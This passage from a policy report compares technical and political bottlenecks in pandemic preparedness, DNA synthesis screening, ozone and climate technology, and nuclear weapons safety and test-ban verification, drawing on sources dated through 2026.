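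The large trials of COVID-19 vaccines alone lasted 105 days, so faster vaccine design would not be enough to meet the goal. Developers would also need to test prototype vaccines against each dangerous family of viruses in advance, and regulators would need to accept a blood measurement, such as antibody levels, as evidence that a new version works. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccines for epidemics, bases its plan on such prototypes. For a virus from an unfamiliar family, regulators may have no measurement they could trust.

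The United States has reduced its support for mRNA vaccines. In 2025 its health department cancelled about $766 million of awards to Moderna for pandemic influenza vaccines, and that August it began winding down 22 other mRNA projects worth nearly $500 million. The department argued that mRNA vaccines protect poorly against respiratory infections and that the money should go to broader vaccines. It is partly right about infection, but it ignores the vaccines' protection against death and how quickly they can be developed, which is the main reason to keep the method for a disease that does not exist yet. This political decision may therefore create a technical bottleneck in responding to a new pandemic.

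### The tools that are still missing

Nobody has licensed a *broad-spectrum vaccine*, one that would protect against a whole family of viruses, including members that have not yet infected people. Such vaccines are hard to make because the immune system mostly attacks the exposed parts of a virus, which mutate fastest. In 2021, CEPI began a $200 million programme to develop vaccines that would each protect against many coronaviruses.

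*Early detection* is possible for known diseases but harder for a new virus, because ordinary tests look for a genetic sequence that has already been identified. Laboratories can instead sequence all the genetic material in sewage or patient samples, but a new virus would be a tiny fraction of it, so the method needs a lot of expensive sequencing. The potential gain is large because, if infections double every three days, an outbreak found 12 days earlier is a sixteenth of the size.

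Cheap air cleaning would help against any airborne disease, including one that nobody has identified. If ventilation replaces a room's air *v* times an hour and a device adds the equivalent of *e* changes, the concentration of germs falls to *v*/(*v* + *e*) of its earlier level. *Far-UVC (222 nm) efficiently inactivates an airborne pathogen in a room-sized chamber* (Eadie et al., 2022) reports a test of lamps whose short-wavelength ultraviolet light is thought to be safer for skin and eyes than that of older germicidal lamps. The room had three air changes an hour and the lamps added the equivalent of 184, so the concentration fell to 3/187 of its earlier level, a reduction of 98.4 percent.

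That result comes from a test in one chamber sprayed with bacteria. It does not show how many fewer people would fall ill, since people also meet in homes, buses and bars. The lamps can also produce some ozone. Filters and ordinary ventilation already work, so air cleaning is only partly a technical bottleneck. Cheaper devices and trials in real buildings would help, but building owners have little incentive to pay to protect visitors.

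### Whether DNA suppliers must screen orders

A future pandemic might also start with a deliberate release. Companies make DNA to order from sequences that customers submit, and in 2006 one sold a fragment of smallpox DNA without adequate checks. Suppliers can screen orders by comparing each one with known dangerous sequences and checking who the customer is. Screening works only if nearly every supplier does it, because a malicious buyer can look for one that does not.

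No country appears to require all its DNA suppliers to screen their orders. The United States has come closest. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reports that a policy issued on 5 November 2026 requires recipients of federal life-science funding to buy only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA, using software that a federal agency has tested. The policy also covers benchtop machines that print DNA in a laboratory. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. But the policy takes full effect only in October 2027, a later president can revise it, and it does not bind privately funded buyers.

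Elsewhere the rules are weaker. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Mehta and Hopkins (2026) list a California statute for the state's public universities, voluntary guidance in Britain, and a New Zealand bill that stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms. The European Union's proposed Biotech Act would make screening compulsory, with fines of up to 5 percent of global revenue, and they expect it to be adopted in 2027. In *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers have screening that outsiders can identify, though some of the others may screen without saying so.

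Unusually, much of the industry wants regulation. Screening costs money and delays orders, so a supplier that skips it may win the customer. Gammack makes this point in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, drawing on experience as an executive at a DNA company. Requiring every supplier to screen would remove that advantage. Mehta and Hopkins think American requirements alone could reach about half of global orders, because foreign suppliers would have to comply to sell in the United States.

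The main bottleneck is therefore political. In the United States, bills covering all suppliers have support from both parties but have not passed Congress. A technical problem is also growing. Current software mostly recognises sequences that resemble known threats, and Gammack warns that AI can redesign a sequence so that it looks unfamiliar but keeps its dangerous function. A buyer can also split a sequence into pieces that look harmless separately. If legislators write today's screening method into law, suppliers could soon be complying with a test that no longer catches the most dangerous orders.

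## Price and emissions records for cheap safe substitutes

In 1986 an alliance of American firms that made and used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) endorsed international limits on them, much as DNA suppliers now want rules that bind their competitors. CFCs were the usual coolants in refrigerators and air conditioners, and manufacturers also put them in spray cans, foam and solvents. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland had warned in 1974 that CFCs rise into the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them up and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, the gas that shields the ground from most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light.

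### The ozone treaty and its substitutes

Cheap substitutes for CFC propellants in spray cans existed before the treaty, and the United States and a few other countries banned most CFC sprays in the late 1970s. Substitutes for refrigerators came after the treaty. Chemists already knew of promising compounds, but they cost more to make than CFCs and no law required anyone to buy them. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, cut back its search for alternatives around 1980, when further regulation looked unlikely. In 1986 it said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market.

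Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, when a substitute for CFCs was expected soon, and promised to halve CFC use by the end of the century. Commercial plants making HFC-134a, which replaced CFCs in refrigerators and car air conditioners, opened from 1990. Governments tightened the treaty as the substitute came on sale, agreeing in 1990 to phase out CFCs completely and in 1992 to bring the industrialised countries' deadline forward to 1996.

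American producers expected limits at home and did not want to lose sales to European firms that faced none. CFCs were also a cheap commodity, while only a few companies had the skill to make the replacements. The American government had its own reason to act, because its officials calculated that cutting CFCs would prevent enough skin cancer to repay the cost many times over, even if no other country joined in.

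Other governments had less to gain, so the negotiators added trade measures. Members could not buy CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and later could not sell CFCs to them. Each new member therefore raised the economic cost of staying out. The protocol took effect only once countries with two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund that paid the additional cost of switching. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after the fund was created. Every member of the United Nations has since ratified the protocol.

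CFCs also trap heat. Barrett's *Getting to Zero* cites an estimate that the Montreal Protocol cut greenhouse gas emissions four times as much as the Kyoto Protocol aimed to. But HFCs, which are substitutes for CFCs, trap heat too, and governments did not agree to phase them down until 2016.

The CFC phase-out is a limited guide to climate policy because only a few chemical companies made CFCs, while nearly every industry burns fossil fuel. Substitutes for fossil fuel have also needed far more public money to become cheap than substitutes for CFCs did.

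### How a learning rate works

A *learning rate* is the percentage fall in a technology's cost each time cumulative production doubles. At a 20 percent learning rate, cost falls to 80 percent of its original level after one doubling, 64 percent after two, and about 11 percent after ten (0.8¹⁰).

Ten doublings also multiply cumulative production by about a thousand. Each doubling requires twice as many units as the last at 80 percent of the price, so it costs 1.6 times as much. The eleventh doubling costs about 110 times as much as the first. A small country or a foundation can therefore pay for a doubling only while a technology is new.

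Eric Beinhocker and Doyne Farmer of Oxford University make the best-known case for using this effect deliberately. In *A New Strategy for Climate*, written after the Glasgow climate summit of 2021, they report that over the previous ten years the cost of solar power fell by 85 percent, batteries by 65 percent and wind power by 47 percent. Coal, adjusted for inflation, cost about the same as in the late nineteenth century. They argue that governments have spent 30 years trying, with little success, to make dirty energy expensive, and should instead concentrate on making clean energy cheap.

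### Who paid for the early doublings

Satellite builders were among the first customers for solar cells, since they had few other ways to get power in orbit. Germany later created the first very large market. From 2004, German law let owners of solar panels sell their electricity to the grid at a favourable fixed rate, which other customers paid for through their bills. According to Beinhocker and Farmer, Germany had less than 1 percent of the world's people but installed more than half of the world's new solar capacity between 2004 and 2010. China then took over, increasing its solar capacity from 0.3 gigawatts in 2008 to 205 in 2020.

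Buyers of phones and laptops paid for much of the early progress in batteries, and governments followed with subsidies for electric cars. Barrett cites an estimate that promoting electric vehicles cost Norway about €1,370 per tonne of carbon dioxide avoided, more than ten times Sweden's carbon tax, the highest in the world in 2021. That is a very expensive way to cut Norway's own emissions, but the spending makes more sense if it helped make electric cars cheaper and better for everyone else.

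The treaty models in the game theory section do not predict such generosity. It was mostly unintended, which partly explains it. Beinhocker and Farmer write that the falling costs were usually an accidental side effect of policies adopted for other reasons.

### What price records can show about cause

The price of solar modules fell 22-fold over these years. At a learning rate of 20 percent, that would take almost 14 doublings. Even China's 680-fold expansion is about nine and a half doublings, enough for an eightfold fall. World capacity grew by a smaller multiple because it did not start near zero. Either the learning rate for modules was much higher than 20 percent or something besides production helped lower the price.

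A price series alone cannot show whether rising production made solar panels cheaper. Suppose panels became 10 percent cheaper to make every year purely because of advances in other industries, such as chip-making, while cumulative production happened to double every 2.1 years. Costs would fall 20 percent per doubling, so an economist would calculate a learning rate of 20 percent even though production had contributed nothing. Lower prices can also increase production, because cheaper panels sell better. Prices can also differ from costs, since manufacturers with too many factories may sell at a loss.

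Beinhocker and Farmer concede that correlation is not causation, but they cite aircraft in the Second World War, whose costs fell sharply as production rose steeply. This is better evidence than solar, because the war, not falling costs, determined how many aircraft governments ordered. Nuclear power is a counterexample, since it has become more expensive since its first commercial use in 1957. Analysts also tend to plot cost curves for technologies that succeeded.

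Barrett cites a study by Kavlak and colleagues (2018) that attributes 59 percent of the fall in solar costs to public and private research, 22 percent to economies of scale and 7 percent to learning by doing. Barrett adds that research mattered most in the early years. If these shares are right, subsidising sales alone would have lowered costs much less. But companies do research because they expect to sell the result, so Germany's subsidies may account for part of the 59 percent.

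### Emissions in 2025 and 2026

Global greenhouse gas emissions are not clearly falling, which suggests that cheap clean technology has not solved the political problem. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) put 2025 emissions at the equivalent of 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, about 0.1 billion less than in 2024, a difference far too small to distinguish from error. Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) reproduces a UNEP summary that compares governments' pledges for cutting emissions with what would be needed.

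| Cut from 2025 emissions | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| New national pledges, carried out in full | 5–8% | 11–15% |
| Needed to stay below 2°C | 11% | 24% |
| Needed to return to 1.5°C by 2100 after the smallest possible overshoot | 18% | 45% |

Even if governments keep their conditional pledges, which depend on things like foreign aid, emissions in 2035 would be 6 billion tonnes above the 2°C path and 16 billion above the 1.5°C path. UNEP says warming will now certainly pass 1.5°C.

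According to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026), warming could reach 2.8°C by 2100 on current policies. Carrying out the pledges and continuing with similar efforts would lower that by only 0.2°C, to 2.6°C. Meeting every net-zero target as well would lower it to 2.1°C. The larger obstacle is therefore that governments have not promised enough, or have set their biggest targets for dates decades away.

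Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects that carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and cement will fall 0.4 percent this year, to 38.2 billion tonnes. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) gives a range from a fall of 1.5 percent to a rise of 0.6 percent. Oil emissions are down 1.9 percent because the war in Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz and raised prices, while coal emissions are up 0.6 percent. Total carbon dioxide emissions, including those from deforestation and peat fires, will reach a record 43.3 billion tonnes.

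New solar and wind power and electric vehicles will avoid about 0.5 billion tonnes of CO₂ this year, two-thirds of what rising demand would otherwise have added. That only slows the rise in emissions, so the fall in 2026 needed the oil shock or some other help. Pierre Friedlingstein, who led the work, attributes about half of the fall to the war, according to We Demain's *Émissions de CO₂* (2026). That estimate may give renewables too much credit. Even if their deployment accelerates, the researchers expect clean technologies to offset only 64 to 79 percent of demand-driven growth by 2028. Corinne Le Quéré, a climate scientist on the team, expects emissions to rebound when the oil crisis ends (Gulf News' *Fossil fuel emissions fall due to Iran war, renewables* (2026)), as they did after the financial crisis and COVID-19.

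Cheap technology has had its clearest effect in electricity, where it competes directly with fossil fuels. *Global carbon emissions and decarbonization in 2025* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that power station emissions fell 0.9 percent in 2025 while total fossil emissions rose 0.7 percent. According to CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026), 40 countries that produce 26 percent of fossil emissions cut theirs significantly between 2016 and 2025 while their economies grew, up from 22 in the previous decade. India is not among them, and its emissions will rise 4.4 percent this year.

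### Why cheap clean power does not simply replace coal

A new clean plant has to compete with old fossil plants as well as new ones. Suppose solar power costs $40 per megawatt-hour and power from a new coal plant costs $70, but an existing coal plant needs only $30 for fuel and upkeep because its construction is already paid for. Investors will build solar instead of new coal, but the existing plant's owner will keep burning coal. Coal power emits roughly a tonne of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, so a carbon price just above $10 per tonne would make the old plant more expensive than new solar. If solar cost $60, the carbon price would have to exceed $30. Cheaper clean technology therefore makes an effective carbon price easier to pass, but doesn't always make it unnecessary.

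*Beyond Force* (2023), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, raises a different objection. Customers care about the price and reliability of electricity at the socket, and a solar plant that produces cheap power for eight hours a day cannot give them a cheap, reliable supply without storage, transmission lines or backup. ITIF argues that, by this standard, even wind and solar are still uncompetitive for most users much of the time. Batteries have become cheaper since then, which weakens the argument, particularly in places that are sunny all year.

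Grid expansion and permitting are partly implementation problems. Engineers know how to build a transmission line, but somebody has to pay for it, and the authorities and landowners along the route have to agree. Beinhocker and Farmer list grid investment, "a thicket of regulatory issues" and the shortage of capital in developing countries among the barriers that cheaper equipment will not remove. In a message on the 2026 UNEP report, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to invest in grids and storage and called the emissions gap "a leadership gap" (The Brussels Times' *‘Overshoot is not surrender’* (2026)).

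### Technologies that are not yet cheap

Some of the remaining problem is technical. Steel, cement, aviation and shipping have clean alternatives in development, but they cost more than the dirty versions. ITIF distinguishes technologies that will become competitive if demand grows from those that never will in their present form, so that producing more of them only requires more subsidy. For the second group, it wants research into new designs, such as batteries that do not use lithium-ion chemistry. The distinction is useful but hard to apply in advance. For much of their history, solar panels would have looked unlikely to become competitive, and government forecasts kept underestimating how fast they would improve.

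The US Department of Energy's "Earth Shots" aim to cut the cost of clean hydrogen by 80 percent and that of long-duration storage by 90 percent within ten years. If storage costs fell 20 percent with each doubling of cumulative production, reaching the storage goal through production alone would take just over ten doublings, or about one a year. Research would therefore have to provide some of the reduction.

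The largest unfinished technology is the removal of carbon dioxide from the air. UNEP's path back to 1.5°C needs about 320 billion tonnes of permanent removal this century, an average of some 4.3 billion a year. Planting forests can provide part of this, but deforestation still releases more than new forests absorb. According to the Global Carbon Project, newer methods, such as machines that filter air, offset less than 30 minutes of each year's fossil emissions, or about 2 million tonnes. They would have to grow about 2,000-fold to remove 4.3 billion tonnes a year. Even at $100 a tonne, another Earth Shot goal, removing all 320 billion tonnes would cost $32 trillion, and a government would have to pay because nobody would buy removal for its own sake as they buy electricity.

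### Carbon prices, standards and technology treaties

Studies of carbon prices have found small effects. Barrett cites estimates that the European Union's emissions trading system cut emissions by 3.8 percent between 2008 and 2016, and that British Columbia's carbon tax cut manufacturing emissions by 4 percent. Kyoto's targets reduced domestic emissions by about 7 percent in countries that had them, but production moved elsewhere and the effect on world emissions was at best zero. The 40 economies that cut emissions while growing may also have moved production abroad, which their figures would not show because they count emissions where companies burn the fuel.

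Beinhocker and Farmer use the 3.8 percent estimate as their main evidence that pricing has failed, and describe it as the result of 15 years. But the estimate stops in 2016, and the price ranged from about €5 to €35 a tonne, far below what most economists think necessary. This shows only that a low price failed. American trading schemes for sulphur dioxide, which mainly covered power companies, cut emissions sharply at a fraction of the expected cost.

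Their political argument is stronger. Industries lobby for free permits and exemptions, and voters dislike visible taxes. France dropped a fuel tax increase after the "yellow vest" protests of 2018, although 78 percent of French people regarded the environment as a major concern. In the United States, a 2009 bill to cap emissions passed the House by seven votes but never reached a Senate vote, even though it would have given away more than 85 percent of the permits in its early years. By 2021, only about 0.8 percent of world emissions carried a carbon price consistent with the Paris Agreement.

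They prefer clean-energy requirements, vehicle standards, tax incentives and public purchasing, which they say have cut carbon emissions. They show that such policies expanded markets, but they give no estimate of avoided emissions to compare with the European one. They also expect cheap clean energy to create companies and workers who will defend climate policy. But the United States has withdrawn from the Paris Agreement despite having a large clean-energy industry.

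Neither side would rely on a single policy. Beinhocker and Farmer would still raise the price of fossil fuel at "every chance we get". Barrett would negotiate technology treaties like those in the game theory section, one industry at a time. Airlines would switch to synthetic fuel made from hydrogen and captured carbon dioxide, and ships to ammonia. Ammonia engines, like hydrogen cars, become useful only once enough places sell the fuel. Steel made with hydrogen is less suited to such treaties, because a steel buyer gains nothing from other countries' clean furnaces unless their experience makes the technology cheaper. Barrett calls the analysis a first look, and there is no record yet to test the model against.

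In his model, research also serves to turn a collective-action problem into a coordination game, as well as to lower costs. In some cases this research would be worth its cost to all countries together but not to any one alone, so they would have to agree to share the cost. In 2021 governments spent about $30 billion on clean-energy research, less than in 1980.

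## Engineering work that reduced nuclear risk

Engineers have made nuclear weapons less likely to explode by accident, harder to steal and easier for a rival to count. The world had about 70,000 warheads in 1986 and has about 12,000 now. Governments decided on those cuts, but they would have found many of them hard to accept without a way to check on each other. Engineers have not invented anything that gives the nuclear powers a reason to give up their weapons, in the way that cheap solar power gives a country a reason to stop building coal plants.

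### Safer warheads and coded locks

In January 1961 an American B-52 bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs near Goldsboro. One came down by parachute and completed most of the steps needed to detonate. Parker Jones, a safety engineer at Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, concluded in 1969 that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. B-52s carrying hydrogen bombs also crashed at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and near Thule in Greenland in 1968. In both crashes the conventional explosive in some of the bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion.

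From 1968, American rules required that the chance of a significant nuclear explosion be below one in a million if a warhead's conventional explosive went off at a single point, as it might in a crash. Engineers also protected the firing circuit with "strong links" and "weak links". A strong link blocks electricity from the detonators unless it receives a signal that an accident is unlikely to produce. A weak link is a part the circuit needs that fails early in a fire, disabling the weapon before the heat can damage the strong link. Many newer warheads use a conventional explosive that impact or fire is very unlikely to set off.

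The US Defense Department listed 32 serious accidents with nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980, none of which caused a nuclear explosion. This is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because even if each accident had carried a 9 percent chance of a nuclear explosion, there would have been about a one in twenty chance of none in 32 accidents. Some of the early bombs also could not have caused one because they were being carried without their nuclear cores. Confidence in the safety of modern warheads therefore rests mainly on tests of their parts.

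Safety reduced performance, as it does in the race models. The less sensitive explosive is heavier for the same energy, and the US Navy kept the older kind in its W88 submarine warhead to preserve the missile's range and payload. A panel led by the physicist Sidney Drell questioned that choice in 1990.

Coded locks address a different danger, that someone who has a weapon will use it without authority. A locked weapon will not arm without the right code. Members of Congress who toured Europe in 1960 found American bombs on allied aircraft, sometimes with only one American sentry on guard. President Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe in 1962.

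Many officers resisted the locks because a code might fail to arrive in wartime. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote in 2004 that Strategic Air Command kept the codes for its Minuteman missiles set to eight zeros until 1977. The Air Force has denied this. If Blair was right, this was a clear implementation gap, because the locks had been officially adopted but provided no protection. American missile submarines had no comparable lock until the late 1990s.

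### Uranium, plutonium and the Soviet arsenal

Obtaining highly enriched uranium or plutonium is the hardest part of making a bomb, so guarding or eliminating these materials reduces the risk from thieves and from new nuclear states. Uranium containing less than 20 percent uranium-235 is impractical for weapons. But many research reactors that the United States and the Soviet Union exported during the Cold War ran on uranium enriched to about 90 percent, and some of these reactors were on university campuses.

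Since 1978, an American programme has been converting research reactors from highly enriched to low-enriched uranium fuel. A fuel plate has to hold roughly the same amount of uranium-235 as before, so going from 93 to just under 20 percent enrichment requires about 4.7 times as much uranium in each plate, and engineers had to develop denser fuels. More than 100 reactors and similar facilities have since converted or shut down, although some of the most powerful still lack a suitable fuel. This comes close to Weinberg's idea of a technological fix, because once the old fuel has been removed, the site's safety no longer depends on how well anyone guards it.

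When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, its strategic weapons were in four new countries, some of which could barely pay their guards. Drawing on studies partly funded by foundations, Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar persuaded Congress to let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million in the first year on securing and dismantling the weapons. The money paid for cranes, cutting equipment, secure railcars, fences and radiation detectors. By the end of 1996, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had sent more than 3,000 strategic warheads to Russia. By the programme's count, about 7,600 warheads had been deactivated by 2013, and more than 900 intercontinental missiles, about 500 silos, 155 bombers and 33 submarines had been destroyed.

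Under a separate commercial deal, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium between 1993 and 2013 and sold it as fuel for American power stations. Officials estimated that the uranium was enough for 20,000 warheads.

These totals overstate how much the programme changed. "Deactivated" means that workers had taken a warhead off its missile or out of service. Russia dismantled the warheads itself, where Americans could not observe the work, and it would probably have retired many ageing missiles anyway. The programme also wasted some money, including about $95 million on a plant to dispose of rocket fuel that Russia then used for space launches. Nobody knows how many thefts it prevented. Still, the work used ordinary engineering that Russia could not afford at the time, and outside funding got it done quickly while Moscow was willing to cooperate. Russia let the original agreement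 lapse in 2013 and ended most joint work on securing nuclear material the following year.

### What satellites and inspectors can count

Satellites can photograph missile silos, bombers on a runway and submarines in port. The American-Soviet agreement of 1972 therefore limited missile launchers, and the two countries promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. But a photograph cannot show how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone. Under New START, which took effect in 2011, Russian and American inspectors could make up to 18 visits a year, choose a missile and count its warheads, which were covered to hide their shape. They could also use radiation detectors to check objects that their hosts said were non-nuclear.

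Inspectors had no way to count warheads in storage, and New START left those out.

### Telling underground tests from earthquakes

In July 1958 scientists from East and West met in Geneva to work out how to police a ban on nuclear tests. The N.Z. Press Association's *Geneva Report* gives their main recommendation, a worldwide network of 170 to 180 control posts. Underground tests were the hardest to police, because only their seismic waves can be detected from far away, and earthquakes make seismic waves too. According to the CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban*, the scientists expected to identify at least 90 percent of five-kiloton events, but one-kiloton explosions only in unusually favourable conditions.

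They had based these estimates on a single underground explosion, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier test of 1957. The United States carried out more underground tests in October 1958. James Fisk, who had led the American scientists at Geneva, told officials that the new data were considerably more reliable, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*. The data also showed that explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the Geneva scientists had assumed. In March 1959 an expert panel considered how a government might hide a test. *Memorandum From Berkner to Killian* reports its conclusion that a tester might be able to weaken the signal reaching distant stations.

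The same panel proposed improvements that would strengthen the network without more staffed posts, according to the U.S. State Department's *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement*. But some events would remain doubtful, and inspectors would have to visit those sites. By early 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three. That year's treaty did not cover underground tests, partly because of a general perception, described by Richards and Zavales, that seismologists could not monitor them adequately.

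That perception was soon out of date. The U.S. State Department's *Talking Paper* describes a research programme that included standardised seismic instruments around the world. About 120 stations were operating by the late 1960s. The nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades, which gave seismologists many events to study.

Seismologists learned to combine several clues to tell explosions from earthquakes. Many earthquakes start far deeper than anyone can drill, which rules out an explosion. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, whereas an earthquake slips along a fault, so some stations first record a push and others a pull. Explosions also produce weaker surface waves than earthquakes that send equally strong waves through the Earth's interior. Adding up the signals from a group of instruments cancels much of the background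 noise. In theory, 16 instruments can detect a signal four times weaker than one instrument can, as Kitov (2026) explains in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*.

By the late 1960s seismologists could detect underground nuclear tests as well as governments had wanted in 1963. The comprehensive test ban took almost another 30 years, so technical doubt cannot have been the only obstacle. Weapons laboratories wanted to test new designs, and doubts about detection gave opponents of a ban a respectable argument.

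Such doubts delayed a 1974 treaty that limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. According to Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*, it was still stuck in the US Senate in the 1980s over claims of Soviet cheating. The rock under the American test site in Nevada absorbs more seismic energy than the rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan, so a legal Soviet explosion could look too large to an analyst who used a formula based on Nevada. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its own test site, and the treaty took effect in 1990.

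### A monitored ban that is not in force

Governments adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 and began building its monitoring network, which detects waves in the ground, oceans and air and samples the air for radioactive particles. The CTBTO, which runs the network, reports that 307 of 337 planned facilities are certified and says they can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more (CTBTO, 2026), a tenth of the yield for which the Geneva scientists had promised reliable results. Floyd (2026), in *Less testing was a choice. So is the future*, adds that the network detected every test North Korea has declared. Floyd heads the CTBTO and has an interest in its success, but the North Korean record is a demanding check because the network had no advance notice of when the tests would take place.

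The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named countries ratify it. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists the nine whose ratifications are missing. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified it; India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed; and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. According to Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), Russia did so to put itself on the same footing as the United States. The bottleneck is now political rather than technical, but the treaty has still had an effect. Countries carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests before it opened for signature in 1996 and fewer than a dozen since.

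The remaining technical doubt concerns very small explosions. In February 2026 the United States accused China of a secret test at its Lop Nur site on 22 June 2020. The American case rests on a magnitude 2.75 signal at a station in Kazakhstan that officials considered inconsistent with mining or an earthquake (VCDNP, 2026). China's Foreign Ministry (2026) denied the accusation. The CTBTO found two very small events 12 seconds apart, too weak for it to determine the cause. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* was also inconclusive.

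Kitov estimates that the network's catalogue for that region is complete only above about magnitude 4. A magnitude 2.75 event shakes the ground about 18 times less than a magnitude 4 event. He searched three days of recordings again with a newer method, which compares each signal with those of known events nearby and can lower the detection threshold about tenfold. It found 30 possible events, 12 of them on 22 June, mostly at hours that suggest mining. Analysts have not checked this computer-generated list, so it does not confirm or rule out a test.

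Inspectors could look for evidence on the ground, but the treaty allows inspections only once it is in force, so the political failure to bring it into force leaves the technical question open. In *The CTBT at 30* (2026), Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, asks the nuclear powers to agree on voluntary checks at their test sites in the meantime. *Neutrino monitoring of explosions for excluding fission yield* (2026) proposes one such check. Nuclear explosions release a burst of neutrinos, particles that pass through rock almost unhindered, so a detector near a test site could help a government show that an explosion there was only chemical.

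The importance of very small nuclear tests is disputed. The 2012 American technical review concluded that Russia and China would probably need several explosions of more than a kiloton before they could deploy strategic weapons unlike those they had already tested, and that monitors would probably detect those explosions. Even so, President Trump responded to suspicions of very small tests by threatening to resume American testing.

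### Proving that a warhead is real

A treaty that limited every warhead, including those in storage, would need inspectors to confirm that an object about to be dismantled was a real warhead. Its owner would not let them see the design. One approach is to have a computer read the radiation detector and show the inspector only a green or red light, but then each side has to trust the electronics.

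In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a method in *Nature* for checking that an object is a real warhead without revealing its design. It uses an idea from cryptography, the zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Inspectors shine neutrons through the object onto detectors that contain no electronics and record each hit as a bubble. Beforehand, the owner secretly loads each detector with the bubbles that a real warhead would prevent from forming.

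Suppose a detector would collect 5,000 bubbles with nothing in the way and 2,000 behind a dense part of a real warhead. The owner preloads it with 3,000 bubbles, so a real warhead brings the total to 5,000. Every other detector also ends at 5,000, so the inspector sees a blank image. Chance variation is about 71 bubbles, the square root of 5,000. If the owner has swapped the dense part for something that lets 2,400 neutrons through, the total is 5,400, and the excess of 400 is large enough to reveal the fake.

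The owner could try to cheat by preloading the detectors with a pattern that suits a fake. To prevent this, the inspector decides at random which set of detectors to use on the object and which to use on a reference warhead known to be real. A pattern that suits a fake will not suit the reference, so a cheating owner has an even chance of being caught in each round and less than one chance in a thousand of going undetected through ten. The inspector might pick the reference from a missile on duty, since a country is unlikely to rely on fakes for its defence.

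The 2014 work was a design with computer simulations. In 2016 Philippe, Goldston and colleagues tested the method on arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes, and it detected differences between them without revealing the arrangement. In 2018 Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian tested a different method that uses gamma rays to identify particular isotopes. It could tell when lead had replaced the depleted uranium in a mock-up. These tests show that the physics works, but the laboratory objects were much simpler than a warhead in its container at a military base. Weapons designers would also need to be confident that the methods reveal no secret information. Researchers working on agreements about AI face a similar problem, since a company would want to prove what its chips had computed without revealing its model.

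### Advances that made the balance less stable

Some engineering, such as putting several warheads on each missile, increased the danger. If destroying a silo takes two warheads, an attacker with one warhead on each missile uses up two missiles for every one it destroys, and gains nothing by striking first. With ten warheads on each missile, one missile can threaten five silos. The 1972 agreement made this worse by limiting launchers but not warheads, so both countries fitted more warheads to the launchers they were allowed.

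Improvements that look like maintenance can also increase the incentive to strike first. Kristensen, McKinzie and Postol argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2017 that a new fuse, which the US Navy installed while refurbishing old submarine warheads, roughly tripled the power of American missiles to destroy hardened targets. Satellites used to verify a treaty can also help to find targets. So anyone funding technical work on nuclear weapons should ask whether it would make striking first more attractive, even if its purpose is safety.

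### The treaties in 2026

New START expired on 5 February 2026. It had limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each (Kyiv Independent, *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions*, 2026). Verification had hardly worked since 2023, when Russia halted inspections and data exchanges (Fox News, *No limits, no inspections*, 2026), though both governments said they were keeping to the limits.

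Russia offered to keep observing the New START limits for a time, but the United States wanted a new agreement that included China. Africanews' *US, Russia Seek New Arms Talks as Last Nuclear Pact Expires* (2026) reports that China refused to join while its arsenal was so much smaller than theirs. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months. In October, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there was no bilateral dialogue with the United States (Vedomosti, *Рябков*, 2026).

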